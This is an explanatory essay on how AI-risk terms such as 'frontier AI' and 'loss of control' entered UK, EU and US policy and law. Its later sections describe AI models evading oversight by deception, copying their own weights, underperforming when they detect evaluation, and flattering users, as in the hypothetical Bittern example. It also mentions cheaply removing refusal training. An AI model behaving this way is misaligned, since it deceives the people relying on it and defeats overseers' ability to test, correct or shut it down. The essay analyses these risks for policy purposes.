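In Britain the prime minister came to use the newcomers' language. In March 2023 the government had promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described its position as still "keenly light touch" at the end of May, when the extinction statement came out. By September Politico's European edition was reporting that Silicon Valley "doomers" with links to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans. In October he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" at the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host at Bletchley Park, according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes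 countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023).

A week later Sunak gave a speech in London about humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a "superintelligence", with extinction as a possible result. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) proposed "Dr Doom" as a nickname, a mild joke from the Spectator, a magazine usually friendly to Conservatives. After the summit, Kuszynski (2023) was much harsher in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, published on ConservativeHome, a website for Conservatives that the party does not run. She credited the organisers with a noble aim, but argued that Silicon Valley's proponents of "x-risk" had dominated the meeting and that this "was a waste of time". In Washington, the complaint that present concerns were being neglected often came from people who wanted more regulation of tech companies, but here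 it came from the right.

People who studied the summit described a more mixed event. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* listed "rogue AI" as one of four main categories of risk under discussion, alongside subjects such as misuse by criminals and terrorists. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, said "doomer-ism" dominated some of the discussions, "but by no means all". Meta had sent Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, and Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, to argue the optimists' case. The commentary also reported that Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed to the limits that energy and water supplies put on runaway AI.

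British civil servants rarely criticise a prime minister's policy in public, so this account names few of them. Matt Clifford, whom Sunak had appointed as his representative for the summit, appeared before a House of Commons committee the week after it. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he told the members that Friday was his last day and that he was going back to the private sector. The chairman reminded him that it had been an "AI safety" summit, then asked about a definition. A month later, the six members of Congress complained to NIST about unsettled definitions.

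### From "effective altruist" to "doomer"

In November 2025, two years after Bordelon's first article, the charge about money came from inside the White House. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their funding to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been convicted of fraud. She put the total at more than $1 billion and called the result "top down" rather than grassroots.

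Weiss-Blatt's finding that a few donors paid for most of the field is consistent with everything Politico had reported, but it is not enough to support Sacks's conclusion about public opinion. The billion dollars covers research on existential risk as well as campaigning, and technical research at a company does not change many voters' minds. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to isolate the effect of American philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which the donors did not pay anyone to warn about.

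An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI posed unprecedented risks. The spokesperson did not mention extinction or effective altruism in the reply.

In 2023 critics had said that the donors' interest in distant catastrophe would spare the tech companies from regulation. Sacks, who wanted as little regulation as possible, later accused the same donors of stirring up demand for it. Advocates who had softened their vocabulary to satisfy the earlier critics gained nothing with him, because he objected to the funding and the regulation.

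By February 2026 the "effective altruism" label had spread to disputes that were not about extinction. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism". The EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces his message. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that his decision to designate the company a supply chain risk followed months of negotiations. Another senior Pentagon official had already called its chief executive "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Someone with no connection to effective altruism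 could support both of Anthropic's restrictions on civil liberties or arms control grounds.

### New names

Many of the people and groups under attack had stopped using the old labels by then. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it rather outdated. The Legal Priorities Project, whose name echoed the movement's "global priorities research", had become the Institute for Law & AI. In November 2025, days after Sacks's post, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The post did not cause the change, since choosing a new name takes a foundation longer than a week. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to work with donors beyond its founding couple. Wasil's later edits to his post fit the same pattern of dropping old labels.

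People other than advocates also stopped using the term "AI safety." Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of technical systems at Delft University of Technology, dropped it because he considered it tainted and thought listeners would mistake him for one of the advocates.

Dropping a label carried a risk for advocates that dropping jargon did not. A staffer loses little if a visitor puts "misalignment" into plain words. But if he leaves out who pays his salary and she later reads it in Politico, she has reason to doubt the rest of what he told her. Lazzaro had used the word "covertly" about Open Philanthropy's influence in 2023, although the foundation's grants were public. Renaming a group makes the charge of covert influence easier to repeat, unless the group discloses its old name.

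## How "frontier AI" became an official term

Governments adopted the term "frontier AI" in the same years that advocates were dropping the labels for their own movement. The phrase was unfamiliar to most officials in the summer of 2023, but by the end of 2026 three US states had written it into law. Their definitions could determine whether an AI developer had to publish a safety plan or had no duties under those laws.

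### From guided missiles to dangerous models

"Frontier" has long been a term of praise. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, cites the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the adjective as "pioneering, innovative" and gives a 1955 example about guided missiles. The post found "frontier AI" in news archives from about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, for example, China's science minister promised to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic articles it found, from 2019, were also by Chinese researchers and concerned medicine and finance. These writers mostly used the phrase to mean new and promising research.

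The term "frontier AI" came to imply severe risk in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used it for very powerful foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten the public's safety, and proposed rules for them. Developers train foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. It described the second, which forum writers called misaligned AI, in words that an official could understand without a glossary.

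The word "could" mattered because the researchers did not think any existing model was that dangerous. They wanted developers to assess risks before training and release, so the rules had to apply to models whose abilities nobody had yet measured. They also left out narrow systems, even deadly ones. Other researchers had used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules, and it had generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should cover such a system.

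The paper's 24 authors included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the Oxford institute that Nick Bostrom directed. Eight others listed affiliations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, and the rest came from think tanks, universities and a law firm. Some disagreed with including danger in the definition and preferred to define the frontier by capability alone, because a regulator would otherwise have to judge how dangerous a model was before knowing whether the rules applied to it.

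Companies soon published a definition of that kind. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which Fortune's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described as possibly the first true AI lobby. The forum defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" (*Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*). Read literally, this covered nothing the four companies had already released. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* remarked that the term was not necessarily widely accepted yet.

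The British government adopted the term six weeks later. In April it had promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the group. On 7 September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a statement to Parliament, a minister explained that the new name acknowledged the group's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The definition UKTN (2023) reported that day, of models whose capabilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security", matched a July GovAI blog post word for word.

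By the Bletchley summit, the definition no longer mentioned danger. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is close to the Forum's wording, and it uses "general-purpose", which Anderljung and colleagues had avoided because the EU was using the term in its AI Act. Danger appeared instead in the reasons for holding the summit. The government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that the most dangerous capabilities were likely to appear at the frontier, and also in some of the narrow systems that the July paper had excluded.

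The Taskforce kept its new name for only eight weeks. On 2 November the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the Taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The definition of "frontier AI" lasted longer in government papers, although the term later confused some of the MPs that the campaign group ControlAI briefed.

### What a regulator can do with the term

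"Frontier model" refers to a product, and "frontier developer" refers to the company that makes it. An agency can list such companies, ask them for documents and fine them, which it cannot do with "x-risk" because that term refers to an outcome.

The term also lets people who disagree about the danger agree about who should report. Under the summit definition, a model counts as frontier based on how it compares with other models, so a forum writer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent and a senator who puts it at zero can classify it the same way. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency for frontier developers "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for more detailed rules.

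The American statutes define "catastrophic risk" separately from "frontier", listing harms such as help with making weapons of mass destruction. Legislators can therefore argue about the harms without reopening the question of which firms the law covers. The July paper, by contrast, included danger in its definition of a "frontier" model.

Advocates deliberately chose the term for its usefulness. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the EA Forum, compared "frontier AI" with five alternatives, including "AGI" and "superintelligence". It recommended "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced current models, but warned that AI governance should not deal only with those models.

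Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for frontier developers, while the state laws that later adopted the term rely mainly on disclosure.

### A line at 10^26 operations

A phrase such as "today's most advanced models" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know before it starts training whether the law will apply. In an appendix to "Frontier AI Regulation", Anderljung and colleagues suggested counting the arithmetic operations used in training, and gave 10^26 as an example. That many operations would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second.

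They listed several advantages of counting the computing used in training. The count is simple and objective, and a developer can estimate it in advance. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and a developer that can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. But they did not endorse the number, and wrote that none of the approaches they had considered seemed fully satisfying.

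Legislators used the term "frontier" anyway. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill called these "covered models" but would have created a "Frontier Model Division" with the power to change the computing threshold from 2027. The EU had set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*.

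California's next attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. In the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), "large developer" became "large frontier developer" as the bill advanced, and the "safety and security protocol" that companies had to publish became a "frontier AI framework". The final text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

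New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used the same computing figure but added a $100 million cost threshold. It also covered some cheaper models with similar capabilities, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amended version became law in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

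Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it was the first state to make developers hire independent auditors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for each state.

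### Who is covered in New York

Suppose a Brooklyn company called Marlowe Systems builds a chatbot model called Bittern. The original training run uses 8 × 10^25 operations, and reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers, uses another 3 × 10^25. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts both stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so Bittern is a frontier model and Marlowe is a frontier developer.

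Marlowe had revenue of $400 million last year, so it does not count as a large developer. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, Marlowe will have to publish a short report with each new frontier model, including facts such as its intended uses. It will also have to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It will not have to publish a frontier AI framework, register with the state or send regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of Bittern. If a cloud company with revenue of $20 billion bought control of Marlowe, the state would combine their revenues and Marlowe would have those duties too, even if Bittern never changed.

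Pell Labs, a rival with better algorithms, uses only 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model that matches Bittern on every test. Pell earns $2 billion a year but has no duties under the Act. New York's original text might have covered Pell, depending on how its model was made.

A hospital group that adapts Bittern to write discharge letters is also outside the Act, because it did not itself use 10^26 operations. An accredited New York university that trains an equally large model for academic research is outside it too. A chemical company that used 2 × 10^26 operations on a system that only designs toxic molecules would not be a frontier developer, because that system is not a foundation model.

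The reporting requirement is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous each product is. Marlowe must report and the chemical company does not have to, though most people would worry more about the chemical company.

### Objections and replies

Gina Helfrich, of the University of Edinburgh, argued in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that people should reject the term "frontier AI". She attributed it to promoters of the idea that AI is an existential risk. In her view, it feeds hype, turns attention from the harms AI already causes to speculative ones, and evokes colonial conquest.

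The phrase's history complicates Helfrich's account of its origin. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation who took part in the summit, blamed OpenAI for coining it. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked for a source, the best candidate he could offer was the July 2023 paper, and he pointed out that most of its authors were not from OpenAI. Chinese officials and researchers were using the words five years earlier, so neither camp invented them. Helfrich's claim is stronger if it is about the meaning, because the early examples did not suggest catastrophe.

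Her point about hype also applies to the everyday use of "frontier". A company that says it builds frontier models is advertising, and warning about the models' dangers can also sound like boasting about their power. Making Science Public compares the term to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest either pioneering work or existential danger.

However, companies that New York law labels large frontier developers must register and help pay to run the office that supervises them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register by 1 January 2027. The cost is modest, since the maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and a company may think the prestige is worth it.

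The complaint about present harms was loudest before Bletchley. Stilgoe called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, saw no evidence of an existential threat and pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Anderljung and colleagues had written that governments should also urgently address the risks of current systems, and that frontier rules would cover only part of the problem.

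Events have weakened Stilgoe's half of this complaint. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Sharkey's half still stands, because the facial recognition error that led to Robert Williams's arrest would fall outside all three state laws, whatever the size of the company responsible.

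It is less clear whether frontier laws *prevent* action on such harms. In October 2026, seven months after amending the RAISE Act, New York's governor signed a separate law to protect minors from manipulative chatbots. This shows that one state could address both, but not that ministers could have done so at a two-day summit.

The most practical objection is that the 10^26 threshold stays fixed while the frontier moves. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross it with models that are no longer remarkable, and as algorithms improve, more capable models will stay under it, as Pell's did. The British definition has the opposite fault. It adjusts automatically, so a model that is as dangerous as before can stop counting as frontier AI because someone else released a better one.

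Anderljung and colleagues foresaw much of this. They called frontier AI a "dynamic category" and suggested a formula that would lower the computing threshold as algorithms became more efficient. California instead requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, giving weight to tests that outsiders can verify. The legislature does not have to act on the advice. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The revenue test deals with part of the problem by sparing small firms the heavier duties, but it does not address efficient models below the computing threshold. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

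### Advocates, companies or officials

Researchers who took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously worked with company staff to supply the meaning of "frontier AI" that the British government first adopted. People from the same circle also advised the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists Paul Christiano as a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, along with the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, Wasil's employer, later became one of the Taskforce's partners.

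The companies' influence shows in the second British definition, which dropped the danger clause and came to resemble the Forum's. The resemblance doesn't prove that the government copied the Forum, since some contributors to the July paper had also wanted a definition based on capability. The summit paper says only that it built on "a number of existing" definitions. The companies' influence on California's law is easier to document. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made "frontier AI frameworks" an industry practice. The law made these frameworks compulsory and kept the companies' name for them.

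Officials and legislators made the choices that gave the term legal force, including the revenue threshold, with advice from a small group of people who often change employers. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, two Coefficient Giving, and one the California emergency services office that receives incident reports under SB 53. The report discloses all these moves. It also lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces.

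Companies are now proposing their own definitions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft that borrows California's language and would override some state laws. The plan behind the draft would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Pell's $2 billion would meet the revenue test, but the company would still be exempt if Congress set the computing threshold at 10^26. Marlowe, with $400 million in revenue, would be exempt unless its research budget exceeded $1 billion.

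## How alignment was written into official texts as loss of control

The definitions of "frontier AI" decide which companies a law covers, but lawmakers also have to name the dangers those companies must guard against. Officials in London, Brussels and Washington mostly wrote about control rather than misalignment, and by 2026 the phrase "loss of control" appeared in an EU code, bills in Congress and California's law.

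Misalignment and loss of control overlap, but they are not the same. A misaligned system may still obey, and people may lose control of a system for reasons other than misalignment.

### Bletchley and the G7

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* at the November 2023 summit (UK government, 2023). They warned that substantial risks from frontier AI may come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

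The words "relating to" leave open whether misalignment causes the control problems or is one of them, and this vagueness may have made the phrase easier for so many governments to accept. The declaration is not binding. The countries resolved to cooperate, and they encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". That sentence is the closest the declaration comes to a request, and it does not mention alignment.

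The declaration lists the countries but not the people who drafted it. Britain hosted the summit, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment for years, sat on the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Someone who knew the field's vocabulary may therefore have seen a draft, but the evidence is circumstantial.

Advocates were fairly pleased with the Bletchley Declaration. A contributor to the EA Forum discussion *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded its wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, but noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or the death of every human. The contributor was more impressed by which countries had signed, and hoped for enforceable treaties.

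In the same week, the G7 group of rich democracies issued a voluntary code for AI developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" among the risks that developers should test for, but it does not mention alignment. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* took this as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. That reads a lot into one item in a list of seven, since the G7 asked companies only to devote attention to the risk "as appropriate".

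### The recital

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) repeats the Bletchley phrase almost unchanged. Both texts refer to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a match too long to be a coincidence. The recital credits the phrase to "international approaches" without naming the declaration.

Most of the recital's other specific risks come from the G7 code, again nearly word for word. The G7 wrote of "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", which seems to be missing a comma after "design", and the recital repeats the error. Both also include the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The EU had taken part in the summit and the G7 process, so its negotiators were borrowing from documents it had already accepted. This probably helped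 them avoid an argument about what alignment means.

The recital calls all these dangers "systemic risks". Regulators already used that term for bank failures that spread through the financial system, and the EU had used it in its law on large online platforms. In the AI Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale to the products and services that other firms build on a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the next recital, defines these capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them.

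Systemic risk is a much wider category than existential risk. The recital lists misalignment alongside biased models, disinformation and breaches of privacy. It does not mention extinction, although extinction would clearly qualify. The list covers the concerns of both advocates worried about misalignment and critics who had complained that talk of catastrophe crowded out present harms.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act does not by itself require a company to do anything. In EU legislation the articles create duties and the recitals explain them. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *Nilsson* case in 1998 that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the articles. Recital 110 also only reports that international approaches have "identified the need to pay attention" to the risk of losing control of AI.

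*Recital 114* and *Recital 115* outline the binding duties, which are to test models with systemic risk, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but doesn't mention control or alignment. A company could therefore argue that the legislature never required it to look for misalignment. A counterargument is that "safety" is wide enough to include an AI system that nobody can shut down, and that courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles.

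### The code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to meet these duties. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter cites Recital 110 as one basis for its list, so a recital with no legal force of its own helped to produce a detailed set of commitments.

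The code also specifies how misalignment relates to loss of control, which the Bletchley Declaration had left vague. It names loss of control as the risk and lists "misalignment with human intent or values" as one of several things that may lead to it, along with self-replication, deception and resistance to having goals changed.

More is known about who shaped this wording than about who shaped the other texts. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and drew on comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Markus Anderljung, whose paper had defined "frontier AI" in terms of severe risk. Given their involvement, it is not surprising that the wording resembles concerns raised on the forums.

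CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers following the code must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The recital mentions discrimination and privacy in the same paragraph as alignment, but the code puts them in a longer list of examples for companies to consider when they look for further systemic risks. The code therefore gives misalignment more weight than the recital did, and gives less to some of the harms that critics cared about most.

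For each of the four risks, a signatory describes scenarios in which the harm could happen, tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It sets risk tiers in advance, at least one of them above what the model has reached, and states which safeguards each tier requires. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk. It reports all this to the EU's AI Office.

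Companies don't have to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that his company would not, saying that the code went beyond the Act. A company that refuses still has the duties in the Act and must show in another way that it meets them. It can also argue that those duties don't cover loss of control, whereas a signatory has in practice accepted that they do.

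The chairs had written the code for 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They also endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

### Washington's versions

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

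Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, explained in published notes why the definition covered more than a model's behavior at release (CNAS, 2023). Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can often undo this training for a few hundred dollars. Scharre described all three examples as potential national security risks.

The order's third example treats misalignment as a capability. A model qualifies if it is good at escaping oversight, whether or not it is inclined to, just as it qualifies if it is good at finding flaws in software. The first and third examples resemble dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues had listed in a paper that July. The White House may have drawn on the paper, but the order does not name its sources.

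The order told the Department of Commerce to require companies to report on the training and safety testing of such models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His own order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models. Officials will identify those models with a classified test of their cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. On that description, the scheme would not cover a model that deceives its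 overseers but is poor at hacking.

Congress has kept the subject alive in bills. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which has the longest definition of any of these texts. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

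- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators"
- subverts oversight or shutdown
- behaves unpredictably in some other way "so as to be harmful to humanity"

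The fifth item describes misalignment in plain English, and the bill's separate definition of "scheming behavior" covers a system that hides its true objectives. The bill uses the word "alignment" only once, in a passage about matching regulations to risks.

The developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy would report to Congress each year on the results, including whether AI might escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence.

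However, the developer would only have to take part, so it could still sell a system that behaved deceptively in every test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill would not let the department regulate developers and offered no new money. It still called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and expected it to grow into active regulation. The bill has no legal force yet, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action on it since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

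The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, uses the idea of control twice, with very different thresholds. A model "evading control" of its developer or user is a catastrophic risk only if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident also includes "loss of control", whether or not anyone is hurt. California's law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Obernolte's bill does not define the phrase, so a developer would have to guess when a model's failure to follow instructions counts as loss of control.

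### Goals and conduct

Legislators have a good reason to avoid a duty to make AI "aligned", because an inspector would have trouble disproving a company's claim that its system was aligned. Nobody can yet identify the model weights that hold a system's goals, so an inspector has to infer the goals from what the system does. Two systems with different goals can act the same way for a long time.

The word "alignment" also doesn't specify whose intentions count. The EU code lists misalignment with human intent separately from misalignment with human values, because a system can follow a user's intent while helping him commit fraud.

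Questions about control are easier to answer. An inspector can ask whether the system stopped when its operator told it to, whether it switched off its own monitoring, and whether staff managed to retrain it. Logs may show the answers, and a company can run the test again. Officials can also set reporting deadlines for such events. Under the EU code, a company that learns that a model's weights have left secure storage has five days to send a first report to the AI Office. The deadline is the same whether a thief took the weights or the model copied them itself, so the company does not have to establish what the model was trying to do before it reports.

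When official texts treat misalignment as loss of control, they can miss a misaligned system that meets every condition for being under control. Suppose that Bittern, Marlowe Systems' model from the earlier example, has learned to seek its users' approval instead of giving them good advice. It follows every instruction. It tells a hospital manager that her plan to cut night staff is sound, because managers rate it more highly when it agrees with them. She could shut it down at any moment, but she sees no reason to. The EU code's category of harmful manipulation would not clearly cover this either, since it concerns strategic attempts to influence large populations or powerful people.

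Forum writers fear a more dangerous version, in which a system obeys because it is not yet strong enough to disobey. Nobody would lose control of it until it stopped obeying, and an incident report would then come too late.

The EU code deals with part of this problem by testing capabilities. Companies must define their tiers by what a model can do, such as evading oversight or copying itself, and may add its "propensities", or tendencies. A company can therefore argue that its model is safe because it would fail if it tried to escape. This argument is sensible for a weak model and requires no knowledge of the model's goals. Once the model can escape, the company must instead show that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not try.

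Capability tests also depend on the model performing as well as it can. The code's glossary defines deception to include a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Signatories must allow a safety margin for capabilities the tests miss, but they have to set it without knowing how far the model may have under-performed.

One requirement comes closer to alignment, because each signatory must tell the AI Office how it intends its model to behave, including which principles the model should follow, which of them take priority and which requests it should refuse. An official can then compare this written account with the model's behaviour, but only with behaviour that somebody has observed. In this comparison, "intent" means what the company wrote down before release.

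### How much counts as losing control

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which grew out of the Bletchley summit, uses "loss of control" more narrowly than the laws and bills do. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described hypothetical scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The 2026 edition uses essentially the same meaning. The report summarises research for governments and imposes no duties.

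The EU definition requires only that people can no longer "reliably" direct, modify or shut down the model, and it does not address whether they could regain control. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition is much broader, because only its last item mentions harm. The table applies three of the texts to invented events involving Bittern, assuming that both bills had become law and that Marlowe sold the model in Europe and had signed the EU code.

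| Event | EU code: must Marlowe report it? | Hawley-Blumenthal bill: loss-of-control scenario? | FRONTIER Act: critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop tells Bittern never to refund more than $50, and it refunds $60 | No | Yes | Unclear, but unlikely |
| Engineers order Bittern to stop, and it works on for two hours without hurting anyone | Probably not, though it may be a "near miss" to keep on record | Yes | Probably |
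| Bittern copies its own weights to an outside server | Yes, within five days | Yes | Yes |
| Bittern seeks approval instead of giving good advice, but obeys every order | No | Yes on paper, if anybody could prove it | No |

The first event shows the problem with a very broad definition. Every chatbot sometimes breaks a rule its operator set, so every system the Department of Energy tested would produce loss-of-control scenarios. Officials would have to separate minor cases, such as an unauthorized refund, from serious ones, such as an escape, with no guidance from the statute. The breadth would do limited damage in this bill because no penalty follows from an incident, but it would matter more in a law that required companies to report each one.

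There is also a case for defining loss of control broadly, because minor disobedience is the evidence most likely to be available before a disaster. A department that collected only reports of irrecoverable failures would get them too late to use. The narrow sense in Bengio's report works for describing the worst outcome to a minister, but a law that required companies to report only such outcomes would be nearly useless.

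The differences also affect what advocates can truthfully tell a legislator. The Carnegie Endowment report described models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, which is loss of control as Hawley and Blumenthal define it. If the developers could still shut those models down, it was not loss of control in the sense used by the International AI Safety Report. An advocate could therefore tell a senator that loss of control has already happened, and a company lobbyist could deny it, without either of them lying.

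## California's two bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed two bills on catastrophic harm from AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 used different vocabulary and imposed much lighter duties, and either change might explain why he signed it.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

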